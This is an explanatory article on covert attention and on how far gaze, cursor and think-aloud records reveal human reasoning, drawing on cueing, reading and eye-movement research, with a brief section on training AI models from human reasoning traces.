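# Covert attention and whether gaze, cursor and think-aloud records show how people reason

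## What a record of behavior is supposed to show

A behavioral trace is a record of what someone does while working on a task, such as where they look, how they move a cursor, or what they say aloud. Psychologists, economists and interface designers collect traces because a person's answer usually doesn't show how they reached it. AI researchers now also train models on traces, hoping the models will learn how people think as well as what they conclude. All of these uses depend on inferring thought from behavior, which is not always sound.

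Suppose a shopper is choosing between two jars of coffee on a screen. Jar A costs $4 and holds 100 grams; jar B costs $6 and holds 200 grams. An eye tracker records her gaze, the browser records her cursor and a microphone records her voice. She looks at A's price, A's weight, the photograph of B and then B's weight, but never at B's price. Her cursor drifts toward A, then moves to B. She says, "This one's cheaper by weight," and clicks on B.

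She is right, at 3 cents a gram against 4. But she needed B's price to make the comparison, and the gaze log doesn't show her looking at it. She may have read the price out of the corner of her eye, remembered it from last week or guessed it. She may also have liked the photograph and come up with the reason afterward. The gaze log shows where her eyes pointed, within the tracker's margin of error. The cursor log shows that her hand went toward A first, perhaps because A tempted her, or perhaps because she started moving before she had decided anything. The sound recording shows that she could state a good reason when she clicked. Inferring how she chose from these records requires some knowledge of eyes and attention, and some assumptions.

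### Eyes and attention

People view a scene through a series of eye jumps, called saccades, separated by pauses, called fixations. A fixation typically lasts 200 to 300 milliseconds, according to Hayhoe (2026) in *Eye Movements*, though shorter and longer ones are common. The visual system suppresses the smeared image that arrives during a saccade, so people collect visual information during fixations. Researchers therefore usually reduce a gaze recording to a list of fixations, each with a location and a duration.

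The eyes have to move because only a small central part of the retina, the fovea, resolves fine detail. It makes up 1% or less of the retina's surface, but about half of the visual cortex processes its signals (Vater, Wolfe and Rosenholtz, 2022, *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*). Vision scientists measure size in degrees of visual angle; a thumb at arm's length covers roughly two. The standard figure for the fovea's diameter is about 5 degrees, but *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision* warns that scientists who speak of "foveal vision" often mean only its very center, the foveola, which is about 1.4 degrees across. On the screen used in *Regression analyses as a tool for studying reading processes* (Kliegl, Olson and Davidson, 1982), one degree held three characters, so the fovea would cover about fifteen letters and the foveola about four.

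Detail falls off steadily in peripheral vision, which is vision outside the fovea. The zone right next to the fovea is the parafovea. *Crowding changes appearance systematically in peripheral, amblyopic, and developing vision* reports the smallest gap in a test figure that ten adults could judge to a set level of accuracy. It was 2.3 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) at 2.5 degrees from the point of fixation, and 11.4 arcminutes at 15 degrees. For someone 60 centimeters from a screen, those gaps are 0.4 millimeters wide at about 2.6 centimeters from where they are looking, and 2 millimeters wide at 16 centimeters. The print on a large price tag could easily have wider gaps than these.

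Whether people can identify an object in the periphery depends on its spacing as well as its size, because objects that stand close together interfere with one another, an effect called crowding. Stewart, Valsecchi and Schütz (2020), in *A review of interactions between peripheral and foveal vision*, argue that people therefore see something like a texture in the periphery, rather than just a blurrier version of what the fovea would show. The overall statistics are intact, but the individual items are hard to pick out. Without looking directly at it, the shopper might be able to read a "6" that stands alone on a label but not the same "6" in the middle of a nutrition table.

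Overt attention is attending to something by looking at it, and covert attention is attending to something without moving the eyes to it. Experiments have studied covert attention since the 1970s. People can stare at one object while attending to another, as *Imaging the spatiotemporal dynamics of covert attention with a pupillometric probing paradigm* notes, and they can also favor one thing over another within the fovea. Vater and colleagues describe football players who look at the player with the ball while monitoring teammates and opponents peripherally. Some athletes deliberately hold their gaze still because a saccade would briefly interrupt their vision. A gaze log would show where these athletes were looking, which may not be what they were attending to. *Microsaccades and covert attention* states that conventional gaze tracking cannot reveal whether an observer is attending elsewhere.

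Gaze is still informative, because people usually look at what they are attending to. Hayhoe cites a study of people making tea in which almost every fixation was related to the task, such as looking at the tap while filling the kettle and at the spout while pouring. Hayhoe also cautions that where people look may not matter much when the mental work is undemanding.

### Four links from behavior to reasoning

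An argument from a trace to a thought has four links. With the shopper's look at A's price, they run like this:

- **Recorded behavior.** Her gaze rested on A's price for 400 milliseconds.
- **Attention.** She was attending to the price while her gaze rested there.
- **Information used.** The number she saw went into her choice.
- **Reasoning.** She divided price by weight for each jar and took the lower result.

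Each line claims more than the one above it and needs its own support. Even the recorded behavior is a measurement with limited accuracy. The tracker that Kliegl and colleagues used was accurate to within half a degree at least 90% of the time, or about one letter in either direction on their screen. That is easily enough to tell two jars apart, but barely enough to tell two short words apart. Spoken remarks seem to skip the middle of the chain, since the shopper names the information and the rule herself, but the inference then depends on whether her remark describes what she did.

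A researcher who knows what someone looked at tends to fill in how they reasoned about it. A shopper who used all four numbers could have compared cost per gram, or could have decided that $2 extra was fine and the bigger jar looked generous. Both would fit the same gaze log. People can also think without taking in new information through their eyes. In the experiment behind *Eye Movements Do Not Reflect Retrieval Processes*, participants learned facts about people and places, some of which had many facts attached and some few. When tested, they looked longer and more often at the items with many facts. This pattern could be mistaken for a trace of memory search, but it was the same whether participants were looking at the person or the place, and whichever they had looked at first. A model in which retrieval ran independently of the eyes fitted the data. Those facts took longer to remember,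 which gave participants more time to look at the items.

*Visual Attention and Strategic Sophistication in the Strategic Environment Effect*, a recent eye-tracking study of strategic games, also concedes that its fixation data do not record covert attention, parafoveal processing or reasoning from memory.

### The eye-mind assumption

The best-known rule for inferring thought from gaze comes from the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter. In *The role of eye-fixation research in cognitive psychology*, Just and Carpenter (1976) assumed only that "under certain circumstances" the eye fixates whatever corresponds to the symbol the mind is currently processing. Their 1980 theory of reading made the rule general for text. As Kliegl and colleagues describe the theory, readers process only the word they are fixating (the eye-mind assumption) and finish all the processing they can before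 they move on (the immediacy assumption). If both assumptions hold, the time a reader spends looking at a word equals the time they spend processing it.

The eye-mind assumption is that people look at whatever they are processing and process whatever they are looking at. Either claim can be false even if the other is true.

There were good reasons to adopt it. Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter, in *Real Reading Behavior*, point out that readers pass over some words quickly and gaze at others for a second or two, and that the long pauses go with words that need more work. Those pauses can come right on the word that causes the difficulty. Readers cannot extract the meaning of words far out in the periphery, and college students reading scientific prose look at almost every word, though they sometimes skip small ones such as "the" and "of". When Just and Carpenter recorded 14 students reading short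 magazine passages, properties such as a word's length in syllables and its frequency accounted for 72% of the variance in average gaze time per word.

That 72% is weaker evidence than it looks. Kliegl simulated readers who understood nothing and whose fixations landed semirandomly on a text, with jumps of realistic length. Long words still received more gaze time because they are bigger targets. Averaging over more simulated readers strengthened the correlation between word length and gaze time, from .47 with two simulations to .77 with eight. Researchers should therefore compare the effect in real readers with the effect in random simulations, not with zero. Kliegl and colleagues also found that word length and frequency overlap so much that regression cannot cleanly separate their effects. In their data, the number of syllables explained 32% of the variance when entered first but only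 5% when entered after frequency.

Evidence from other tasks doesn't depend on that regression. Just and Carpenter found that when people judged whether two drawings showed the same object at different angles, their gaze switched back and forth between matching parts, with one more switch for every additional 50 degrees of rotation. Random looking is unlikely to produce that pattern. Just and Carpenter also cite work in which gaze agreed with what people said while choosing among cars or solving puzzles that replace digits with letters. This agreement is encouraging, but it isn't quite independent confirmation, because someone who is talking about a letter has a reason to look at it.

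How long people look is harder to interpret than where they look. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* observes that people may look longer at one picture because it takes more mental effort, or because they like the flowers in it.

### Where the chain breaks

Inferring how people reason from where they look can go wrong because people use information they never fixated, fixate information they never use, or think differently when they are recorded. The gaze log looks normal in all three cases, so an experiment is needed to detect them.

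Researchers can test whether people use what they have not fixated by hiding it. A gaze-contingent display is a screen that changes with the viewer's gaze, and it can blank out everything the viewer is not fixating. Just and Carpenter had built one by 1976 and called it "computerized tunnel vision". They used it to show either a sentence or a picture, whichever the person was looking at, and asked whether the sentence was true of the picture. When the sentence was negative, people took about 350 milliseconds longer on the whole task but looked at the sentence only 57 milliseconds longer, so most of the extra time went into comparing it with the picture. Without the display, Just and Carpenter could not have separated reading time from comparison time, because a person looking at the sentence might already have been taking in the picture.

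The same device can reveal what people take in without looking at it directly. *Exploring emotional expression recognition in aging adults using the Moving Window Technique* describes a face recognition experiment by Caldara and colleagues. When viewing freely, East Asian participants looked more at the nose and less at the eyes than Western participants did, but recognized faces just as well. When the screen showed only a window of 2 or 5 degrees around the point of gaze, both groups looked at the eyes and mouth. This suggests that the East Asian participants had been taking in the eyes all along while looking at the nose. The window might also have pushed them into a new strategy, so the result is strong evidence but not proof. A similar test for the shopper would hide B's price whenever she isn't looking at it, and check whether she goes to look or chooses differently.

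To show that people can fixate information without using it, a study needs a task whose answer depends on that information. In *Dissociating Attention and Eye Movements in a Quantitative Analysis of Attention Allocation* (2017), participants saw two rows of three digits, one just above the other, for around 130 milliseconds. The whole display was about one degree across, small enough to fall on the fovea in a single fixation. Participants then had to pick the sum of one row from seven numbers, without knowing beforehand which row they would be asked about. They had time to add up one row but not both. They fixated the same small region whether they correctly added the top row or the bottom one, so their gaze position didn't show which row they had added. The study was small, with eight people in that condition, and the very short exposure forced them to choose one row. When the rows were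 15 degrees apart, correct answers did depend on where people looked.

Reactivity is a change in thinking or behavior caused by the recording method. Researchers test for it by comparing recorded participants with a group that does the same task unrecorded. Recording conditions can be far from everyday ones. The six readers whom Kliegl and colleagues studied read the opening of Camus's *The Plague* in a dentist's chair with their heads against a goggles frame. They expected a difficult questionnaire and had been told not to reread. They may have read much as they would have at home, but their gaze records alone can't show whether they did. Even with a comparison group, researchers can compare only answers and speed, because they have no record of the unrecorded group's thinking, so two groups with equal scores could still have reasoned differently.

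### Valid steps and actual steps

Similar questions arise when AI models are trained on such records. Developers can train a model using only whether its final answer is right (outcome supervision) or train it on the steps that lead to the answer (process supervision). The textbook chapter *Process Oversight* gives the example of a chess player who can't tell which of her moves were good if she learns only that she lost, but can if she gets feedback on each move. In one form of process supervision, called trace imitation, developers train a model to reproduce records of human thinking. For example, the researchers in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) recorded people's gaze as they solved visual problems, then used the fixations to build written reasoning traces for a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text.

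A human step can serve two purposes in such training, and each requires something different from the record. One is to provide an example of valid reasoning. The shopper's remark that B is cheaper by weight is correct arithmetic, and a model could learn from it even if she chose B for the photograph. The conclusion has to follow from the premises, so a developer would want to add the prices and weights she left out. Nobody needs to have thought those steps in that order, just as a student can learn from a worked solution in a textbook without knowing what its writer was thinking.

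A step can also be evidence of how people reason, but only if the trace accurately reflects what the person was thinking. *Process Oversight* lists conditions for trusting a model's own stated reasoning, including that the reasoning leads to the conclusion and that no critical step is missing. Both conditions also apply to people. The shopper's remark meets them only if comparing prices led her to pick B.

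The chapter's example of imitating an expert's procedure avoids the problem because the expert can be a search algorithm solving a maze. The programmer can log every intermediate step, so the log contains the whole procedure. A person's gaze, however, is a by-product of thinking, and much of that thinking may not affect it.

Even an accurate record of how a person reasons may be poor training material for a model. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* notes that human gaze paths reflect limits of perception and memory that vision-language models do not share. A person may look back at a price because she has forgotten it, and a model that still has the number in its input gains nothing by copying her. But a developer who wants a model to predict what shoppers will buy may need a record of that second look, and will also need to know about any price she read without looking directly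 at it.

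## Attending without moving the eyes: the cueing experiments

The shopper could have read B's price out of the corner of her eye only if people can attend to something without looking directly at it. Hermann von Helmholtz found in the nineteenth century that they can. *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search* (MacInnes, Jóhannesson and colleagues, 2020) describes how he kept his eyes on a pinhole of light in a dark room while attending to a region away from it. When a flash lit the room, he recognized letters in that region, but letters elsewhere were a blur. Around 1980, Michael Posner's group at the University of Oregon developed a task that measures this ability in milliseconds, and psychologists still use versions of it.

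### Posner's cueing task

In one experiment from Posner, Snyder and Davidson (1980), *Attention and the Detection of Signals*, each trial ran as follows:

1. The participant looked at the center of a screen and tried to keep looking there.
2. A cue appeared at the center, either an arrow pointing left or right or a plus sign.
3. About a second later, a letter usually appeared 7 degrees to the left or right, well outside the fovea.
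4. The participant pressed a key as soon as the letter appeared, whatever it was and whichever side it was on.

After an arrow, the letter appeared 80% of the time on the side the arrow pointed to (a valid trial) and 20% of the time on the other side (an invalid trial). After a plus sign, both sides were equally likely. On about a quarter of trials no letter appeared, which discouraged people from pressing early. There was only one key, so the arrow couldn't help anyone prepare a particular hand movement.

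The twelve volunteers took 249 milliseconds on average to respond on valid trials, 266 after a plus sign and 297 on invalid trials. Expecting the letter in the right place therefore sped up their responses by 17 milliseconds, and expecting it in the wrong place slowed them by 31.

This would not be evidence of covert attention if people had glanced toward the expected side, and a second is long enough to do so. Posner's group had checked for this in a 1978 study with the same design. Participants' eyes moved more than one degree on fewer than 4% of trials, and those trials made no difference to the result. The group didn't monitor eye position closely in every later experiment, but kept the same instructions and training. When they did monitor it again, eye movements made little difference.

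Another version used a flash instead of an arrow. Posner (1980) described attention as moving along a path that an experimenter could trace over time, and Posner (2014), in *Orienting of attention*, explains the method. A box to one side of fixation brightened, and in some conditions this meant that the target would probably appear somewhere else. For about 200 milliseconds people were faster to detect targets at the brightened box, and after that they were faster at the likelier location. Attention had apparently moved to the flash and then to the likelier location within half a second, but a gaze log would have shown one uninterrupted fixation.

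Cues probably make people readier to press a key, but that doesn't explain the whole effect. Posner and colleagues had eight people move a switch up or down, depending on whether a square appeared above or below a line. They were still faster on the cued side and made no more errors there, whereas responding on less evidence would have led to more errors. In the letter experiment, half the cues also showed which letter was most likely to come, but people responded about equally fast whether that prediction was right (267 milliseconds) or wrong (270). Hawkins and colleagues (1990) later found that cues improved people's sensitivity to a faint change in light in all three of their experiments, although some cues also changed how willing people were to report one.

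People can't easily prevent these shifts either. Crotty, Massa and colleagues (2025), in *A preliminary investigation of the interaction between expectation and the reflexive allocation*, told online participants to ignore dots that flashed at random near one of two lines. Participants had half a second to report which way a line tilted. The 96 who met the accuracy standard were more accurate when a dot had flashed near that line than when it had flashed near the other one, by 5.8 percentage points when dots were rare and 4.5 points when they were common.

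People can also shift attention covertly within the fovea. In another of Posner's experiments, four boxes sat around the point of fixation, and an arrow pointed to one of them. The display was only 1.5 degrees wide, so all four boxes were in foveal view. People were still faster to tell whether a character was a letter or a digit when it appeared in the box the arrow had led them to expect. This fits the digit-adding study described earlier, and it means that a fixation on a price tag doesn't show which part of the tag someone was attending to.

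Posner and colleagues point out that directing attention to a place made detection fastest there, but didn't make up for poor acuity away from the fovea. Without looking at B's price tag, the shopper might notice that it had just changed but still be unable to read the new price.

### Attention reaches the target before the eyes do

Outside the laboratory, people can move their eyes freely, and they usually look at whatever has their attention. In *Saccade target selection and object recognition*, Deubel and Schneider (1996) tested whether attention reaches a target before the eyes do. Participants looked at the center of a screen with a row of characters on each side. A symbol indicated which character to look at next. While they were preparing the saccade, a letter appeared briefly at one of three positions in the row and disappeared before their eyes moved. They then had to identify the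 letter.

Schneider and Deubel report in a later review that people identified the letter well when it appeared where they were about to look, but did little better than chance when it was one degree to either side. This held even when they knew in advance where the letter would be and so had reason to attend there. Their performance depended on where they intended to look rather than where their eyes landed. Hoffman and Subramaniam (1995) likewise found that people identified letters more accurately at the goal of a saccade than elsewhere.

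Kowler, Anderson and colleagues found that participants could attend to one place while preparing to look at another, but when they did better at identifying the letter, their saccades were slower and less accurate. *The role of attention in the programming of saccades* (1995) proposes that attention sets where a saccade will end, while a separate signal triggers it. In Deubel's *The time course of presaccadic attention shifts*, attention moved to the saccade's goal early or late in the preparation period, depending on the task, but performance was always best at the goal just before the eyes moved.

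An exception occurs when two possible targets are close together, because people sometimes make a saccade that lands between them. Wollenberg tested attention just before these saccades and found it spread equally over the two targets, not tied to the point where the eyes landed. If a shopper's eyes landed between two jars in this way, a researcher reading the gaze log would see a fixation on the shelf, or might assign it to the nearer jar, although the shopper had been attending to both.

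### Is covert attention an eye movement that never happens?

In 1987 Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues proposed the premotor theory, according to which people shift attention by preparing an eye movement, whether or not they go on to make it. The theory would explain why attention moves to a saccade's goal before the eyes do. Imaging studies also support it, having found that planning saccades and attending covertly activate nearly the same brain areas, including the frontal eye fields, which help control eye movements. MacInnes and colleagues note that strong electrical stimulation of the frontal eye fields produces saccades, while weak stimulation produces benefits like those of attention.

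Posner had thought his 1980 paper ruled out such theories, because it included evidence that people could attend in one direction while preparing to look in another. He writes that he was "certainly wrong about that," since some later behavioral results favored Rizzolatti. But other results went against the theory. Among the single cells recorded in the frontal eye fields, some were active before saccades and others during covert shifts, but none were active in both. Hunt and Kingstone (2003), among others, used response times to try to separate attention shifts from eye movements. Smith and Schenk (2012) reviewed the behavioral work and concluded that covert attention depends less on planning eye movements than the theory requires. Belopolsky and Theeuwes (2009) suggested a compromise, in which people need saccade preparation more for shifting attention than for keeping it in place.

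Preparing to look at an object can also make it easier to see in a way that covert attention can't. Posner cites a 2013 study of crowding in which people could more easily make out a crowded object once they were preparing to look at it, before their eyes moved. Telling them to attend to it covertly had no similar effect. So the shopper might pick out a "6" in the middle of a nutrition table just before glancing at it, but would gain much less by attending to it with no plan to look.

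Posner now favors an intermediate view, in which attention and eye movements are separate but closely coordinated, perhaps because infants learn to use them together. The question is still open, since other researchers argue that most cells in the frontal eye fields have both sensory and motor functions. The answer matters less for interpreting gaze logs than for understanding the brain, because even if every covert shift is a planned saccade, a saccade that is never made leaves no fixation in the log.

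### The dispute over microsaccades

Even when someone stares at a dot, their eyes make tiny involuntary jumps called microsaccades, sometimes toward whatever the person is covertly attending to. Posner's check wouldn't have caught most of these, because it counted only movements of more than one degree. Attention and microsaccades also involve some of the same groups of neurons, so some neuroscientists began to worry that people might need microsaccades to shift attention. If so, researchers would need to re-examine decades of experiments on attention without eye movements.

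The National Eye Institute's *Attention to objects in peripheral vision is not driven by tiny eye movements* (2022) describes how the institute's researchers tested this idea. They trained monkeys to look straight ahead while attending to the side where a ring had flashed. The monkeys had to release a joystick if a color changed on that side and ignore changes on the other. The researchers tracked microsaccades with high-resolution cameras and recorded neurons in the superior colliculus, a brain area involved in detecting events. Signals from the cued side were stronger than those from the other side.

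This difference was present before the microsaccade began and returned afterward, whereas it should have appeared only after a microsaccade if microsaccades drove attention. The microsaccades did briefly change the strength of the signals, so the two processes aren't fully separate. The study measured brain signals in monkeys rather than human thought, but it answers the specific worry that tiny glances cause the cueing effect. Researchers with fine enough equipment could still use microsaccades as a clue to covert attention, but a single one is weak evidence because they point toward the attended object only some of the time.

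### Two jobs in one fixation

During a fixation, people have to examine what they are looking at and choose where to look next. If they finish examining before they start choosing, a researcher could at least treat the early part of each fixation as time spent on the fixated object alone.

Ludwig, Davies and Eckstein (2014), in *Foveal analysis and peripheral selection during active visual sampling*, found that people analyse what they are looking at and choose where to look next at the same time. Eight observers looked at a striped pattern and judged which way it was tilted. Meanwhile, they had to find the pattern with the highest contrast among three others in the periphery, then look at it and compare its tilt with that of the first. The researchers randomly varied the tilt and contrast of every pattern about every 24 milliseconds. If a chance change in tilt at one moment made a wrong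 answer more likely, the observer must have been using tilt information at that moment. The researchers used the same reasoning to work out when contrast influenced the choice of where to look.

Observers used both kinds of information from the start of the trial. They stopped using the peripheral information 60 to 80 milliseconds before their eyes moved, when it was too late to change the saccade. They continued to examine the fixated pattern until their eyes moved, and kept using some information from the old location after they had looked away from it.

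Observers judged the first pattern's tilt no better when it was the only one on the screen. They should have done better if they had otherwise been switching quickly between the patterns, which would look like parallel processing when averaged over thousands of trials. Making the tilt harder to see didn't affect their choice of where to look either. Their first saccade went to the correct pattern on 63% of trials when the tilt was small and 62% when it was larger, compared with 33% for guessing. Ludwig and colleagues concluded that judging the tilt and choosing where to look next are independent as well as parallel.

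Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe (2022), in *Current foveal inspection and previous peripheral preview influence subsequent eye movement decisions*, accept that the processes run in parallel but dispute their independence. Participants looked at either a face or a meaningless patch of visual noise, then chose whether to look next at another face or another patch. They chose the face more often when they were already looking at a face. A model of the decision fitted best if what they were looking at changed both how evidence for each option built up and when the decision started. Each study's finding may hold for its own task. Ludwig's observers judged tilt in one place and contrast in another, and Ludwig and colleagues suggest that using such simple, separate features may have prevented interference. Shopping is probably closer to the face experiment, because what someone reads on one label can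 change which label they want to see next.

Wolf's group also found that people looked at a picture for less time if they had been able to preview it in their peripheral vision. This is a problem for the eye-mind assumption, because some of the processing may have happened earlier, while they were looking at something else.

### Gaze as a late and partial sample

When people are free to look around, their gaze usually follows their attention, so a gaze log is a delayed and partial sample of what they attended to. If the shopper looks at B's weight, she probably selected it as her next target at least 60 to 80 milliseconds before her eyes moved. This short delay hardly matters to a researcher who wants to know which labels she consulted over ten seconds, but it could matter to one who wants to know which of two labels caught her attention first. The sample is partial because she can attend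 to something without ever looking at it, or attend to only part of what she is looking at.

How much a gaze record misses depends on how often people use information they haven't fixated, which the cueing experiments can't show. They show what people can do when an experimenter tells them to keep their eyes still and shows them one thing at a time on a nearly empty screen. One of Posner's experiments suggests that people avoid covert attention when they can. The target appeared in the same place 79% of the time for a whole block of trials, and participants knew this, but they were no faster there than when all four places were equally likely. Knowing the likely location helped only when a cue reminded them of it on each trial. Posner and colleagues thought that participants had stopped making the effort. In a passage quoted in *Overt and Covert Attention*, William James similarly observed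 that attending to something at the edge of vision without looking at it takes practice and effort.

People seem to find it easier to use the area around their point of gaze. MacInnes and colleagues had students search for a symbol among 24 items on a covered screen, through a window that followed either their gaze or a mouse. They did better with a window 9 degrees wide than with one 5 degrees wide, so they were probably using more than the item they were looking at. With the mouse, they could look at one part of the window while attending to another. They did this to some extent, but it made their searches worse overall. In an earlier experiment by the same group, the mouse had helped people detect changes, so whether separating gaze from attention helps seems to depend on the task.

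People are poor judges of how much they take in. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* describes a virtual reality experiment by Cohen and colleagues (2020), who removed the color from everything except the area around each participant's gaze. Many participants didn't notice, and some still didn't when less than 5% of the display was in color. So the shopper could sincerely say she saw the whole shelf and still have missed B's price. A better test is to hide what people aren't looking at, as researchers have done with upcoming words while people read and with one of two snacks while people chose between them.

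## Reading words that were never fixated

Reading is unusually well suited to measuring how far attention runs ahead of the eyes. Text has a fixed order, every letter has a known position, and a computer can change a word while the reader's eyes are moving toward it. Experiments using this technique have found that people regularly read words without looking at them, and that the time they spend looking at a word depends partly on the words around it. These experiments have also led to detailed models of the lag between attention and gaze, so the case for gaze data is strongest in reading.

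### How far ahead people read

George McConkie and Keith Rayner introduced the moving-window experiment in 1975. As the reader's eyes move, the display keeps a window of normal text around the letter they are looking at and replaces everything outside it with Xs or other letters. Researchers vary the window's size to find the perceptual span, which is the smallest window in which people still read at normal speed.

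For skilled readers of English, the perceptual span extends 3 or 4 letters to the left of fixation and 14 or 15 to the right (Rayner, 2009, *Eye movements in reading, scene perception, and visual search*). On the screen that Kliegl and colleagues used, the fovea would cover about seven letters on each side. So people use letters well outside the fovea on the right and ignore some that fall within it on the left.

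The span is lopsided because people attend in the direction they are reading. *Visuospatial, oculomotor, and executive reading skills evolve in elementary school* notes that the asymmetry reverses in Hebrew and Arabic, which are read from right to left. Poor eyesight away from the fovea doesn't seem to limit the span. Miellet and colleagues enlarged the letters farther from fixation to compensate, and the span still ended about 14 letters to the right.

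People pick up less detail toward the edge of the span. McConkie and Rayner's readers used the lengths of words 12 to 15 characters to the right, but used particular letters no more than 10 characters away. The span also varies between people. In *Eye movements, the perceptual span, and reading speed*, Rayner, Slattery and Bélanger found a larger span in people who read about 330 words a minute than in people who read about 200. In *Correlational analysis of distinct contributions and overlaps*, the spans of 30 readers averaged 8.9 letters but ranged from 2 to 18. A researcher who applied an average span to one person's gaze log could easily misjudge which words that person had read.

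Readers can't say much about what they take in from words they don't fixate. When a display shows only the fixated word and the next one correctly, and replaces the letters in the remaining words with similar-looking ones, people read about 10% more slowly and don't notice that the rest of the text is wrong.

### What they gain from it

Rayner's boundary experiment, also from 1975, changes a single word in a sentence while someone is reading it. Where the word "viewers" will be, the screen first shows another word, such as "readers", or a string of random letters. When the reader's eyes cross an invisible line just before that spot, the computer swaps in "viewers". The swap happens during the saccade, while vision is suppressed, so people typically don't notice it, but they look at "viewers" for longer than if it had been there all along. Researchers call this difference the preview benefit,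 because it depends on what people took in before they looked at the word.

Rayner puts the preview benefit at 30 to 50 milliseconds, and *Do Readers Integrate Phonological Codes Across Saccades?* puts it at 25 to 45, depending on the measure and on what replaced the word in the preview. Vasilev and Angele (2016) combined 93 boundary experiments in *Parafoveal preview effects from word N+1 and word N+2 during reading* and found that false previews slow people down, roughly more so the less they look like words. Part of the measured benefit is this slowdown, so comparing a true preview with a row of Xs overstates how much the true preview helps. With a true preview, people look at a word for an average of 284 milliseconds before moving to another, so a benefit of 30 to 50 milliseconds would save them about 10 to 15% of the time they would otherwise need.

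People carry over mainly letters and sounds from the preview. Reading "tune" normally makes people quicker to recognize "song", but in the boundary experiments that Rayner reviews, seeing "tune" only as a preview didn't help. Vasilev and Angele are more open to the idea that people sometimes pick up meaning this way. A preview helps less, or not at all, when the word someone is looking at is difficult, presumably because they have less attention left for the next one.

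### Skipped words and spillover

Readers don't look at every word. Rayner reports that they fixate about 85% of content words, such as nouns and verbs, but only about 35% of function words, such as "the" and "of". Length is the best predictor of whether they fixate a word. They fixate words of two or three letters about a quarter of the time and words of eight letters or more almost always. They also skip a word more often if the context makes it predictable and, to a lesser extent, if it is common.

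People still read most of the words their eyes skip. Fisher and Shebilske recorded which words people skipped in a passage, deleted those words, and gave the rest to a second group, who had a hard time understanding it. If the first group had understood the passage without reading the skipped words, the second group should have understood it too. People also tend to look longer at the words before and after a skip, so the time they spend on a skipped word is logged under its neighbors.

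Spillover also adds processing time for one word to the fixation on the next. When readers move their eyes on before they have finished processing a difficult word, they fixate the next word for longer. This contradicts the eye-mind assumption that readers fixate a word for as long as they are processing it.

### One sentence, fixation by fixation

Suppose someone reads the sentence "She put the quinoa back on the shelf." The record below is invented, but its times and jumps are ordinary for a skilled reader. According to Vasilev and Angele, a skilled reader's first fixation on a word lasts 247 milliseconds on average.

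| Eyes on | Time | What the reader is probably processing |
|---|---|---|
| put | 265 ms | "She", "put" and "the", and the first letters of "quinoa" |
| quinoa | 330 ms | "quinoa", with little attention left for "back" |
| back | 285 ms | the last of "quinoa", then "back", "on" and "the" |
| shelf | 250 ms | "shelf" |

The reader takes in eight words with four fixations. "She" is close enough to the left of "put" to fall within the span, and the other three skipped words are short and lie within ten letters to the right of a fixation. A researcher who assigned each fixation to the word under it would record no reading time for "She", "on" and both uses of "the".

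The same researcher would conclude that "back" was harder than "shelf", although "back" is one of the most common words in English. The reader spends 285 milliseconds there because of spillover from "quinoa", because "quinoa" left little attention for previewing "back", and because two words are about to be skipped. Researchers can't separate these causes using this fixation alone, but they can with many readers and sentences, for example by replacing "quinoa" with "coffee" and measuring how much less time people spend on "back". The same problem affects language models trained with reading-time data, since the time recorded for a word may have been spent processing a neighboring word.

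### When the eyes move and the mind doesn't

People can also look at words without reading them. In mindless reading, the eyes keep moving across the page while the reader thinks about something else. For *Eye Movements During Mindless Reading*, Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler (2010) had four students read all of *Sense and Sensibility* in 12 to 15 one-hour sessions while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The students pressed a key whenever they caught themselves zoning out. Every two to four minutes, they also answered a prompt about whether they had been zoning out just then. On average they said yes to 9% of the prompts, which suggests that they were zoned out without noticing for about 9% of their reading time. They still answered 81% of the comprehension questions correctly.

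The readers' fixations tended to be longer during these lapses. Reichle and colleagues also concluded that word length and word frequency affected fixation times less than in normal reading, but the evidence for this is mixed. Only 53 prompts caught a lapse, while 553 did not, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected in the smaller group. Word length did have a detectable effect on total viewing time before the prompts that caught a lapse, and the estimated effect was larger than in normal reading.

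Word frequency is a better test than word length of whether people were reading, because even Kliegl's simulated readers, who understood nothing, spent longer on long words. Frequency had no detectable effect in the 5 seconds before a prompt caught someone not paying attention. In the 30 or 60 seconds before the prompt, its effect on gaze duration and total viewing time was at least as large as normal, perhaps because these longer periods included some attentive reading.

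Later studies haven't found a dependable sign of mindless reading in the gaze record. Mézière, Hautala and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading*, combined data from up to eight datasets for each of 11 gaze measures, and only two differed reliably between mind wandering and attentive reading. When their minds wandered, people skipped more words and made fewer fixations per word. The time they spent on a word before leaving it differed by only 0.02 standard deviations.

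The difference in fixations per word was the larger of the two, at 0.9 standard deviations, but it rests on four datasets. Two of them come from a study in which raters identified mind wandering by looking at the eye movements, so the result is partly circular. Programs that combine many features of the gaze record detect mind wandering better than chance, with accuracies of 59 to 74% in the studies that Mézière and colleagues cite. That might be accurate enough to prompt a student to reread a page, but not to establish that a particular person was following a particular sentence, especially since the same review cites estimates that people's minds wander for 20 to 40% of their reading time.

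### Two models of the lag

Preview, skipping and spillover follow regular patterns, which makes fixation times easier to interpret. Researchers have built models that reproduce these patterns, and *Eyettention II* describes E-Z Reader and SWIFT as the two most influential.

In E-Z Reader, people attend to one word at a time. *New Perspectives on Serialism and Parallelism in Oculomotor Control During Reading* describes how they identify each word in two stages:

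1. They check whether the word is familiar, which takes less time if it is common, predictable, short or close to the center of the fovea. Once they finish this check, they start preparing a saccade to the next word.
2. They finish identifying the word. Attention then shifts to the next word.

Preparing a saccade usually takes longer than the second stage, so attention reaches the next word before the eyes do, and the reader previews the word in the meantime. A hard word lengthens the second stage and shortens the preview, so the reader needs longer on the next word once their eyes reach it. In the model, readers skip the next word if it is so easy that they recognize it as familiar while the saccade to it can still be changed. They then cancel that saccade and prepare one to the word after it.

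In SWIFT, people process several words at once and attend most to those near the point of fixation. *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* explains that a random timer, which runs by itself, signals the eyes to move. Difficulty with the fixated word can hold the timer back, according to *Neurophysiological constraints on the eye-mind link*. This happens after a delay, so a hard word may lengthen the next fixation.

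Researchers mainly disagree over whether people identify words one at a time or several together. If they identify several together, a rare word might slow them down before their eyes reach it. Analyses of large collections of natural reading data have found effects like this, but controlled experiments mostly haven't. In *Saccades are locked to the phase of alpha oscillations during natural reading*, 38 people read sentences containing either a rare or a common target word. Their first fixations on the target were longer when it was rare, but their first fixations on the word before it were not.

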